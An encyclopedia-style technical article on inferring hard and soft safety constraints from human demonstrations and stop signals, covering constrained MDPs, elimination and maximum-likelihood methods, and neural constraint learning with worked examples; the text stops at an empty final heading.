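# Inferring hard and soft safety constraints from human demonstrations and stop signals

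## What it means to infer a constraint

Constraint inference means using the way a person does a job, or the moments at which they stop a machine doing it, to work out which limits the person respects. It is also called inverse constraint learning or inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Researchers in robotics and machine learning want these limits in explicit form so that an artificial agent can respect them too. Many such limits are hard to write down in advance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the safe distance between cars on a highway merge, which depends on speed, traffic and weather. Experienced drivers keep that distance without consulting a rule.

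A person walks to the same place every day by a longer route than necessary. If an observer knows that the person wants to arrive quickly and that the shorter street is open, the observer may conclude that something about that street keeps the person away. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) built the method in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* on this reasoning. If an expert passes up a more efficient way of doing a task, that way must break some rule the observer does not know. But the walker may also like the park along the longer route, or may have missed a turn. Much of the subject concerns when an observer can set those explanations aside.

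### The decision problem behind the behaviour

Researchers formalize the task as a Markov decision process. The *state* is the situation at a given moment (which corner the walker stands on), and an *action* is something the walker can do there. After each action the world moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. The *reward* is a number for each state and action that scores progress on the task; for the walker it could be minus one per minute. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of someone doing the task while respecting the unknown constraint.

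The *occupancy measure* of a policy is how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits counting for less:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a \mid \pi)$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast later visits lose weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the occupancy measure sum to one. With this definition, a policy's expected reward is, up to a constant factor, an average of the individual rewards weighted by the occupancy measure. The same is true of any other score, so a limit on one is a linear condition on the occupancy measure, even when it is a complicated condition on the policy.

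Safety enters as a second score. The *cost function* c(s,a) measures how bad each state and action is, and the *budget* ε is the total expected cost allowed. Together they turn the model into a constrained Markov decision process, for which the standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name, published by Routledge:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

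The agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected discounted cost within ε. To solve this problem, a designer starts from c and ε and computes the agent's behaviour. Constraint inference is the inverse problem, which *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines as recovering, from an expert's trajectories, the constraint that the expert satisfies while maximising a known reward.

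Suppose a person can reach a goal by three routes. The first passes through a place A and earns a reward of −2, the second passes through a place B and earns −3, and the third avoids both and earns −4. The rewards are negative because they represent time or effort. The person takes the third route, although someone who cared only about the reward would have gone through A.

### Hard constraints, and two meanings of "soft"

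A hard constraint is one that no permitted behaviour may violate. In the formula, it corresponds to a budget of zero, provided that costs are never negative. Such costs can average zero only if each of them is zero, so a policy with zero expected cost has no chance of reaching a state and action with a positive cost. If the constraint forbids A and B, only the third route remains. The size of a positive cost makes no difference, so a cost of 1 at A excludes it just as a cost of 1,000 would.

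Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express a hard constraint by deleting state-action pairs from the model. Their example starts with a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For one particular car on one particular road, a speed limit removes every state above 100 km/h, and a weak engine removes every acceleration above 4 m/s². The first limit is legal and the second physical, but in both cases an observer who only watches the car sees just that it never exceeds the limit.

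If actions sometimes misfire, a policy usually can't reduce the probability of a violation to zero, so a hard constraint, which sets the budget at zero, may be impossible to meet. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a positive budget. In its example, the limit is 3 units of energy. A hard constraint would apply that limit to every trip, while a soft constraint applies it to the average over trips, so one trip can use 5 units if enough others use less.

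Other researchers use the same word differently. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation and set no budget. Their motivating case is a driver who breaks a speed limit in an emergency. In their grid-world tests, an agent loses 4 points for each straight step and 50 for each violation. It will therefore walk about a dozen extra steps to avoid one violation, but will accept the violation if the detour is longer.

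A penalty for speeding and a budget for it lead to different behavior when circumstances change. If emergencies become ten times as common, a driver who weighs the penalty against the urgency of each trip will speed about ten times as often, but a driver who was already using up the budget cannot speed more often, however good the reasons.

### The price that connects them

Budget and penalty are still close relatives. The link is the *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which folds the cost into the objective. In place of maximising r under a limit on c, the agent maximises the combined score

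$$r(s,a)-\lambda\,c(s,a)$$

with no limit at all. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) uses the name "Lagrangian reward" for such a combination and gives the multiplier its usual reading as a price. The higher the price per unit of cost, the less cost the agent incurs. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) contains a proof that, for a general class of policies, nothing is lost in the value of the best solution when one works with prices. Varying the budget and varying the price trace out the same frontier of best trade-offs between reward and cost.

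If passing through A or B in the three-route example has a cost of 1, the allowed expected cost is 0.1 and there is no discounting, the best policy goes through A on one trip in ten and takes the third route on the other nine, for an average reward of −3.8. Average reward rises by 2 per unit of additional allowed cost, which is the gap between the first route and the third, so λ = 2. After subtracting λ times the cost, the first route scores −2 − 2 = −4, the same as the third, and the second scores −5.

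However, no fixed penalty would make the person go through A on exactly one trip in ten. At a penalty of exactly 2, they are indifferent between the first and third routes and could mix them in any proportion. At 2.01 they would never go through A, and at 1.99 they always would.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a monitoring task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third. Picking between the two available moves at each point with equal probability solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the rewards can ensure that an agent learns a policy that meets the requirement. The constrained and weighted-reward formulations can therefore have the same optimal value but lead to different behaviour. An observer who has inferred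 exactly the right weights may still be unable to reproduce what the demonstrator did.

### People who choose well, but not perfectly

So far the person in the example has been a flawless optimiser, which no real demonstrator is. The usual remedy comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A *noisily rational* demonstrator chooses a trajectory with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward. Scobee and Sastry add the constraint to this model by restricting it to feasible trajectories:

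$$P(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\;e^{\beta R(\tau)}\;\mathbb{1}[\tau\ \text{is feasible}]$$

Here R(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory τ. The last factor is 1 if the trajectory breaks no constraint and 0 if it does. Z is the sum of the exponential terms over all feasible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β describes how closely the person sticks to the task: at zero they choose at random, and as β grows they approach a perfect optimiser. With β = 1, each extra point of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. (The formula is exact only where actions have certain outcomes.)

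Without a constraint, such a person would still take the third route about 9 percent of the time, so one observed detour suggests a constraint but doesn't establish it. Noise also makes the size of the penalty λ easier to infer, because the share of trips through A or B falls gradually as λ rises, and each value of λ corresponds to one rate of violation.

Ziebart and colleagues tested how well the model fits people's behavior, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They fitted reward weights for features such as road type and turns, then predicted the routes of trips held out from the fitting. On 53 percent of those trips, the most likely route matched the driver's over at least 90 percent of the distance, compared with 43 percent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. This is a clear improvement, but on nearly half of the trips the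 driver's route still differed noticeably from the prediction.

AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists noisy rationality among three standard models of behaviour, and adds that the true relation between preferences and actions can be far more complicated. In constraint inference, an observer could mistake ignorance for a constraint, because a walker who doesn't know about a shortcut takes the same route as one who must not use it.

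### Why the reward is usually given

Most methods assume that the observer already knows the reward because, as Gaurav and colleagues explain, it is difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. If the person in the example enjoys the third route so much that its true reward is −1, the reward alone explains the detour.

Chou and colleagues make the assumption for a related reason. An observer can always explain a detour with a *reward correction*, a penalty added to the known reward. Any penalty above 2 at A and above 1 at B makes the third route best. But when the constraint is just another term in the objective, it becomes unclear whether a movement served to avoid the penalty or to do the task better, so the observer has trouble transferring the constraint to a task with a different objective. Holding the task objective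 fixed lets the observer attribute to the constraint whatever the objective doesn't explain, but any error in the assumed objective then ends up in the inferred constraint.

The known reward can be a generic goal, such as least time or least energy, which is easy to state but may be wrong about any particular person. Scobee and Sastry also describe a more convincing option, learning the reward from earlier behaviour. In one of their tests, they learned a reward from recordings of people walking through an empty space, then used it to detect an obstacle from the way people walked once the obstacle was there. The drawback is that this method needs recordings from before the constraint was present.

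### What a demonstration shows and what a stop shows

A demonstration is direct evidence about what is allowed. Under a hard constraint, every place on the third route must be permitted, because a person who respects the constraint went there. The demonstration contains no direct evidence about A or B, so an observer can infer that they are forbidden only by arguing that the person would have gone there for the reward if allowed. The strength of that argument depends on how much reward the person gave up, which was 2 points for avoiding A and 1 point for avoiding B. Demonstrations provide no evidence that a place is forbidden if no sensible route would visit it anyway. Under a soft constraint, even the evidence about what is allowed is weaker, because the demonstrator may have been using part of a budget.

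A *stop signal* is a supervisor's act of halting the machine. Suppose a machine sets out along the first route and the supervisor halts it one street before A. The observer now has direct evidence of danger, which safe demonstrations never supply, but doesn't know exactly where the danger is. The street where the machine stopped may be harmless. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model a stop as a reaction to danger that the supervisor expects further on, given what they believe the machine will do next. More cautious supervisors stop the machine earlier.

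The stop also doesn't reveal the third route, because an intervention marks a behaviour as unacceptable without showing what should replace it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) starts from this limitation. Stops do have one large practical advantage, which is that a supervisor with a stop button only has to recognise trouble. A demonstrator, as Liu and colleagues point out, has to be able to operate the system.

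### From inverse optimal control to constraint inference

The idea of inferring purposes from behaviour is much older than the work on constraints. Scobee and Sastry trace it to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 posed the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find what a control law was designed to optimise, given the law and the system it controls. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* extended the problem to Markov decision processes, where the unknown is the reward. But many rewards explain the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. The noisily rational model of 2008 was one way of choosing among them.

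Before 2018, roboticists had developed ways to infer particular kinds of constraint from demonstrations, mostly geometric ones. That year, Chou and colleagues posed the problem of recovering an unknown constraint shared across many tasks. They presented it as the complement of inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the objective when the constraints are known. Their method could list constraints consistent with the demonstrations, but Scobee and Sastry objected that it offered no principled way to rank them. A year after Chou's paper, they used the noisily rational model to rank constraints for tasks with finitely many states and actions. In 2021, Malik and colleagues replaced the list of forbidden states and actions with a neural network, which let the approach work in continuous spaces. Glazier and colleagues inferred constraints expressed as penalties the same year, and Gaurav and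 colleagues inferred constraints expressed as average budgets in 2022.

Even with newer methods available, researchers still study the original question of how to learn constraints from safe behaviour alone. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) addresses this question, and its test cases include a collision-avoidance constraint for a quadcopter.

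## Finding forbidden states from safe demonstrations

Safe demonstrations contain no violations, so an observer learning a hard constraint from them has to construct examples of violations from trajectories that would have earned more reward but that the demonstrator did not take. Chou and colleagues treat every such trajectory as a violation and infer the forbidden states by elimination. Scobee and Sastry instead calculate how likely the demonstrator's choice would be under each possible constraint.

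### Trajectories that are too good to be allowed

Chou and colleagues define the task as minimising a quantity such as path length or time, so "cheaper" here means better at the task and is unrelated to the safety cost c. The observer knows this objective, the start and goal of each demonstration, how the system moves and what its controls can do. The only unknown is the unsafe set, the states that the demonstrator may not enter.

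Suppose the demonstrator is a perfect optimiser. If another trajectory joins the same start and goal, obeys the known limits and does better on the demonstrator's objective, it must enter the unsafe set, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. In the three-route example, the person's route takes 4 units of time, while the routes through A and B take 2 and 3, so each of the quicker routes must contain something forbidden. If the observer knows that everything else on those routes is safe, this single demonstration shows that A and B are both forbidden.

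On a small grid, a computer can list all the lower-cost trajectories. A car has infinitely many, so the method samples them using a technique called hit-and-run. It starts from one lower-cost trajectory, picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, moves a random distance in that direction within the lower-cost set, and repeats. In the long run, the samples spread evenly over the set.

The method then divides the space into cells and gives each cell z a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Every trajectory contributes one condition:

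$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstration}} O(z)=0 \qquad\qquad \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{cheaper trajectory}} O(z)\ \ge\ 1$$

No cell on a demonstration can be unsafe, and at least one cell on each trajectory that scores better than a demonstration must be. These constraints form an integer program, a problem with whole-number unknowns for which good solvers exist. Any solution is a possible unsafe set, and there are usually many. The method tests each undemonstrated cell in turn by adding the constraint that it is safe and running the solver again. If there is no solution, the cell is in every possible unsafe set, and Chou and colleagues call it guaranteed unsafe.

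A long trajectory that scores better on the task objective than the demonstration is weak evidence, since any of its dozens of cells could be the unsafe one. Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of the demonstration fixed and vary only a short piece, ideally a single point. If changing one point improves the score, the new point must be unsafe. This works when the objective is a sum over steps, so that improving a piece improves the whole.

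An experiment on a 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle tested how much is learned from trajectories shorter than the demonstrations. Each cell is either safe or unsafe, so there are about 33.6 million possible unsafe sets. Four demonstrations alone cut the number to 256, and adding the shorter trajectories cut it to 3. The remaining sets differ only in two cells, at least one of which is unsafe. More shortest-path demonstrations can't resolve this, because no path shorter than a demonstration passes through just one of the two cells.

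The cells can also be ranges of a quantity such as slope. In another test, a robot crosses hilly ground and slips where the slope is too steep. Chou and colleagues divided the range of slopes into steps of 0.005 and recovered the true limit, 0.05, exactly from one demonstration. This is far easier than finding a region of unknown shape, because the observer already knew that the constraint limited slope and only had to find the number.

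Real people waste some effort, so the argument needs a margin. In the three-route example, if the cost of a demonstration may be up to 50 percent higher than that of the best safe trajectory, only trajectories with a cost below 4/1.5, or about 2.7, are certain to be unsafe. The observer can still conclude that the route through A is unsafe, but no longer that the route through B is. With a margin of 100 percent, the observer learns nothing.

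Chou and colleagues also tried a graded margin, using recordings of people steering a simulated car around a box. They treated trajectories with less than 90 percent of the driver's cost as certainly unsafe, and steadily lowered the probability of being unsafe to zero as the cost rose from there to the driver's own. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments.

### Only the edge of a forbidden region is learnable

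Even perfect demonstrators reveal little about the inside of an unsafe set. Chou and colleagues proved that if the system moves at most a distance Δx in one time step, every state that safe demonstrations can prove unsafe lies within Δx of the set's edge. If a demonstrator passed up a better trajectory, the observer can tell which state on it is unsafe only by knowing that all the others are safe. The states just before and after the unsafe one are then safe, so it lies at most one step from a safe state. In continuous time the step length shrinks to zero, so only the boundary can be learned.

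Suppose a robot moves at most half a metre per step and has to avoid a pond ten metres wide. No number of demonstrations around the pond will prove that its middle is forbidden. That hardly matters for this robot, because it can't reach the middle without first landing in the outermost half-metre.

The bigger problem is that demonstrations often fail to prove even this outer strip unsafe. If the objective is path length, a straight piece of a demonstration has no shorter alternative, so the observer can't learn anything from it. The observer also can't prove that an obstacle's long straight sides are unsafe, because every shortcut through them crosses several unsafe cells and the observer can't tell which ones made the shortcut unsafe. The observer learns even less from a vehicle that can barely deviate from its path.

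In the experiments, the guaranteed-unsafe cells tended to cover much less than the true unsafe set. Chou and colleagues got fuller maps by assuming that neighbouring cells tend to be alike, and reconstructed a U-shaped obstacle without error. But maps that rely on this assumption are not guaranteed to be correct. The guarantee also weakens for a system that moves continuously. If the observer checks a trajectory only at intervals, the trajectory may cross the unsafe set between two checks, and the method can then wrongly mark a nearby safe cell as unsafe.

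Later work has addressed some of these limits. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes how to choose the start and goal of each new demonstration so that the shortest safe path is likely to touch the boundary of the unsafe set. This helps only if the demonstrator is available to give more demonstrations.

Chou and colleagues considered the grid their method's largest shortcoming because it scales poorly with the number of dimensions. The robot-control method in *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) also treats trajectories that outperform the demonstrations on the task objective as unsafe, but it describes the unsafe area using inequalities with unknown parameters instead of grid cells.

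*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* removes the need to know how the system moves. It learns a model of the motion from the demonstrations, makes small random changes to the demonstrator's actions over a short window, and keeps the changed versions that score higher in the model. The score includes an estimate of how well the rest of the trip can go, to account for changes that help within the window but do more harm later. If the demonstrator is perfect and the estimates are exact, any version that scores higher must break the constraint within the window.

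A neural network then learns the constraint from the demonstrations and these invented violations. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and the true unsafe regions averaged 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method averaged 0.425, even though it also received recordings of behaviour that might be unsafe.

### Ranking constraints by likelihood

To rank the possible unsafe sets, Scobee and Sastry use the noisily rational model, with the factor β absorbed into the reward. If C is the set of forbidden states and actions, the probability of N independent demonstrations is

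$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N}e^{R(\tau_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[\tau_i\text{ avoids }C],\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau\text{ avoids }C}e^{R(\tau)}$$

If the observer initially considers all constraints equally plausible, the best constraint is the one that maximises this likelihood. If C forbids anything that occurs in a demonstration, one factor is zero, so the whole product is zero. Otherwise, C affects only the normalising sum Z(C), because the rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, and the likelihood is largest when Z(C) is smallest.

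Forbidding C deletes from the sum every trajectory that runs into C. As a share of the original sum, the deleted terms add up to the probability that an unconstrained demonstrator would have run into C. Writing q(C) for that probability and ∅ for the absence of any constraint gives Z(C) = Z(∅)(1 − q(C)), and therefore

$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N\mid C)=\frac{P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N\mid \varnothing)}{(1-q(C))^N}$$

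for any C that the demonstrations respect. The best constraint rules out as much as possible of what an unconstrained person would probably have done, and nothing that the demonstrator actually did.

In the three-route example, the terms of the sum are $e^{-2}$ ≈ 0.135 for the route through A, $e^{-3}$ ≈ 0.050 for the route through B and $e^{-4}$ ≈ 0.018 for the third route, which the person took.

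| Forbidden | Z(C) | Probability of the third route |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.203 | 0.09 |
| B only | 0.154 | 0.12 |
| A only | 0.068 | 0.27 |
| A and B | 0.018 | 1 |

An unconstrained person would go through A two times in three, so forbidding A removes two thirds of the sum and triples the probability of what the observer saw. Forbidding B raises it less, because fewer people would have gone that way. A single detour is weaker evidence under this method than under elimination, but three such walks in a row would have a probability of only 0.0007 without a constraint.

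### Why the best fit forbids too much

The largest constraint in the table has the highest likelihood, and this is true in general. Forbidding one more state that no demonstration visits can only remove terms from Z(C). All the terms are positive, so the sum shrinks or stays the same, and the likelihood never falls. If the observer considers every possible set of forbidden states and actions, the set that forbids everything the demonstrator didn't do will always have the highest likelihood. An agent that obeyed this constraint could only take actions that the demonstrator had taken in the same situation.

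The observer therefore needs a preference for small constraint sets, and it has to come from outside the demonstrations. One option that Scobee and Sastry discuss is to draw up a short list of plausible constraints in advance. Another is to subtract a penalty for size, but then the number of combinations to compare grows exponentially. They chose to build the constraint up from *minimal constraints*, each of which forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature of the situation, and to stop when further additions explain little. Their algorithm is greedy, meaning that it takes the best next step without looking further ahead:

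1. Start with no constraints.
2. For every minimal constraint that no demonstration breaks, compute the probability that a noisily rational demonstrator would break it at least once, given the constraints accepted so far.
3. Take the candidate with the highest probability and measure how much closer it brings the predicted behaviour to the observed behaviour.
4. If the improvement is no larger than a chosen threshold, discard the candidate and stop. Otherwise accept it and return to step 2.

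The measure in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted frequencies of trajectories match the observed ones exactly:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{obs}}\,\|\,P_C)=\sum_{\tau}P_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{obs}}(\tau)}{P_C(\tau)}$$

Scobee and Sastry preferred it to the likelihood because a data set's likelihood depends on the number of demonstrations, so the same threshold would not suit both 10 and 100 demonstrations.

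When every observed walk takes the third route, the divergence starts at −ln 0.09, or 2.41. Forbidding A lowers it by 1.09, and then forbidding B lowers it by another 1.31, to zero. Both reductions exceed the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry chose, so the algorithm accepts both constraints.

With a threshold of 1.2, the algorithm would stop at once with no constraints because the gain from A falls just short, even though B would have passed the threshold once A was ruled out. The greedy choice still guarantees that, after two steps, the accepted constraints rule out at least 75 percent as much probability as the best possible pair would. For longer lists, the figure never drops below 63 percent.

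The threshold can't prevent all mistakes. Suppose there is also a fourth route through a harmless place D, with a reward of −6. Once A and B are forbidden, a noisily rational person would take it about 12 percent of the time. If the observer has seen only one walk, forbidding D improves the fit by 0.13, so the algorithm wrongly forbids it. Twenty walks would probably show that D is allowed, because the chance that none of them goes through D is about 8 percent.

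### How well the ranking works

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid, in which an agent moves from one corner to another by the shortest path it can. The true constraints forbade certain cells, certain directions of movement and one type of ground. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found constraints of all three kinds, all of them correct. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never do that anyway.

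They then varied the number of demonstrations and the threshold, averaging ten runs for each setting. Using fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold produced more false constraints. The most misleading results came from fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, where the inferred constraints could match the observed behaviour very closely even though many were false. A good fit to the demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that the constraints are right.

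Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot wide and used the reward they had learned from walks without the obstacle. The algorithm marked cells as forbidden in the middle of the room, where the obstacle was. It missed some of the obstacle's cells, but the ones it marked were enough to make a walk through any of the others unlikely. It also marked three cells unrelated to the obstacle. Lowering the threshold would have filled in the missing cells but risked adding more false ones.

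False constraints remain a problem for newer versions of the algorithm. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) adapted the greedy search to demonstrators with different preferences. For example, one might prefer walking on grass and another on rocks, while both must stay out of the water. Over 50 simulated data sets, their method found an average of 95 percent of the forbidden cells, but about one in eight of the cells it marked as forbidden was actually allowed. These errors occurred where neither kind of demonstrator had a reason to go. Liu and colleagues class Scobee and Sastry's algorithm as a method for demonstrations that cover the whole environment, which few real recordings do.

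An observer can also report the uncertainty instead of a single best answer. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution over constraints. If A and B each start with a 50 percent chance of being forbidden, the likelihoods in the table give probabilities of 86 percent for A and 76 percent for B after one walk along the third route. After a second identical walk, the probabilities are 98 and 93 percent. A place that no sensible route passes through stays close to 50 percent, which reflects the lack of evidence better than "forbidden" or "allowed" would. A cautious designer could keep an agent out of the doubtful places until someone has checked them.

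### When actions misfire

The likelihood formula doesn't fit an icy path, where the trajectory depends partly on luck and a high-reward trajectory may be rare because it needs good luck as well as good choices. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, therefore model the demonstrator's choices one step at a time, using only what the demonstrator can know at that step. This is the principle of *maximum causal entropy*. It works backwards from the end of the task:

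$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\ln\sum_{a\ \text{allowed}}e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$$

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, averaged over the states s′ that may follow, and V(s) is a softened maximum of Q over the allowed actions. At the start state, $e^{V}$ takes the place of Z(C). Adding a constraint removes actions from the sums, which lowers $e^{V}$. The best constraint is again the one that lowers it most without excluding what the demonstrator did. One backward pass evaluates all the candidate constraints, so the calculation is no more complex than Scobee and Sastry's.

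Near a ledge, where every move carries some risk of a fall, McPherson and colleagues replace the outright ban with a *chance constraint*, which limits the probability that any single move ends in a dangerous state x:

$$P(s_{t+1}=x\mid s_t,a_t)\le\psi(x)$$

A limit of ψ = 0 forbids all risk, and ψ = 1 forbids nothing. The limit applies to the risk of each move, whereas the budget in a soft constraint covers the expected cost of the whole trip. Tightening ψ never lowers the likelihood, for the same reason that forbidding more states never does. The method therefore sets ψ(x) to the largest risk the expert was seen to take, which is the lowest limit the demonstrations permit, unless that would leave some neighbouring state without a permitted move. If the expert never needed to go near the ledge, the inferred limit will make them look more cautious than they are.

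McPherson and colleagues tested the method with 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid where one move in ten slips in a random wrong direction. They fixed the risk limit ψ at 0.25 for every state, so they didn't test whether the method can infer an expert's tolerance for risk. A deliberate step into a dangerous cell exceeds the limit because it has a 90 percent chance of landing there, while walking past the cell carries a risk of only about 1.4 percent.

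By the fifth iteration, the algorithm had recovered the true constraints in the area the demonstrations covered. Its sixth choice, on the edge of that area, was wrong, and the true constraints farther out remained undiscovered.

Shah and colleagues used McPherson's method as a baseline on a 5-by-5 grid. The mean squared error of the inferred constraint was 0.25 for McPherson's method and 0.027 for their own. A likely reason for the gap is that their method learns the demonstrators' reward, while McPherson's assumes that the reward it is given is correct. Their method's ability to handle several tastes doesn't seem to explain the gap, because a version restricted to a single taste also had an error of about 0.027 in a separate comparison.

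### One violation is enough to lose a constraint

Both of the original methods assume that every demonstration is safe, so a single unsafe one can make them miss a forbidden state. Suppose that A and B are forbidden and the observer records 100 walks. The person takes the third route on 99 of them and goes through A on the other. Every constraint that includes A now has a likelihood of zero, so A stays permitted no matter how many safe walks the observer adds. The algorithm can still forbid B, but the resulting model predicts that about 88 of the 100 walks would go through A, when only one did.

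Elimination fails in a similar way. The 99 careful walks imply that something on the route through A is unsafe, but the careless walk marks every cell on that route as safe. No assignment of zeros and ones satisfies both conditions. Chou and colleagues discard any inferred violation that a demonstration contradicts, so A counts as safe here too.

Scobee and Sastry acknowledge the requirement and suggest relaxing it in future work. Until then, someone has to remove the bad demonstrations, and anyone who can recognise them must already know a good deal about the constraint. Reporting probabilities doesn't solve this by itself. If a violation has zero probability under the constraint, the probability that A is forbidden drops to zero after a single violation.

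Chance constraints solve part of the problem because they limit the risk of the chosen move, not its outcome. An expert's accidental slip into a dangerous cell therefore does not rule out the constraint. But in the grid with slippery moves, a deliberate step into the cell would raise its inferred limit from a few percent to 90 percent, which is too high to forbid any move.

Later methods that use neural networks are also vulnerable to demonstrations that break the true constraint. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this by inserting random actions into the expert's behaviour so that some demonstrations contained violations. The more violations the data contained, the more often the trained agents broke the constraint. The most robust method performed fairly well until the violation rate reached 80 percent, but two others deteriorated much sooner.

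Another approach is to ask people which demonstrations are better. The dissertation *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning* includes a method that infers constraints from ranked groups of demonstrations that violate the constraints to different degrees. Bad demonstrations then become useful evidence, but someone has to rank the groups.

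## Learning constraint functions with neural networks

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm works through a list of things that might be forbidden. No such list exists for a robot whose state is a set of continuous measurements. The half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner often used in tests, has a state of 18 numbers, and dividing each into only ten ranges would produce 10¹⁸ cells. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list with a neural network. The network takes a state and an action and returns φ(s,a), the probability that the action is permitted in that state. Similar inputs usually produce similar outputs, so the network also produces estimates for states that nobody has visited, though these aren't guaranteed to be right.

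A trajectory is permitted only if every step in it is, so its value is the product of the values of its steps:

$$\phi(\tau)=\prod_{t}\phi(s_t,a_t),\qquad P(\tau\mid\phi)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}\,\phi(\tau)}{Z(\phi)}$$

In the noisily rational model, φ(τ) replaces the factor that was 1 for feasible trajectories and 0 for all others. Because φ(τ) changes gradually, a computer can use its slope to improve the network in small steps.

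### The training loop

The method alternates between training a policy and correcting the network:

1. Treat 1 − φ(s,a) as the cost, and train a policy to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the cost within a budget close to zero. A Lagrange multiplier rises for as long as the policy exceeds the budget.
2. Run the policy and record which states and actions it visits.
3. Raise φ where the demonstrator goes and lower it where the policy goes.
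4. Return to step 1, until the policy behaves like the demonstrator.

Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the network's output never quite reaches 0 or 1, so the budget is slightly above zero.

Step 3 follows the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is the direction in which a change to the network's weights θ makes the N demonstrations more probable. In the notation of *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, slightly simplified, it is

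$$\nabla_\theta \log P(\mathcal D\mid\phi_\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\phi_\theta(s^{(i)}_t,a^{(i)}_t)\;-\;N\,\mathbb E_{\hat\tau\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\phi_\theta(\hat s_t,\hat a_t)\Big]$$

The first term comes from the demonstrations and pushes φ up, while the second comes from π_φ, the policy trained under the current constraint, and pushes φ down. The net push at any place is the difference between how often the demonstrator and the policy go there.

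In the three-route example, suppose φ starts equal on all three routes. The policy then goes through A 67 percent of the time, through B 24 percent and along the third route 9 percent, while every demonstration takes the third route. Per demonstration, the gradient with respect to log φ is −0.67 at A, −0.24 at B and +0.91 on the third route. Once φ is close to zero at A, the policy goes through B 73 percent of the time, and B has the most negative gradient. The network therefore finds the two forbidden places in the same order as the greedy algorithm, first A and then B.

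The likelihood still favours forbidding everything the demonstrator didn't do, just as it does with a finite list. Malik and colleagues therefore subtract a sparsity term, which grows with the amount of behaviour that the network forbids:

$$\log P(\mathcal D\mid\phi)-\delta\,\mathbb E\big[1-\phi(\tau)\big]$$

The weight δ serves the same purpose as the greedy algorithm's stopping threshold and is just as hard to choose. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) reran the method on four tasks with eight values of δ, and the best value ranged from 0.1 to 0.8.

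### Why the loop forbids too much

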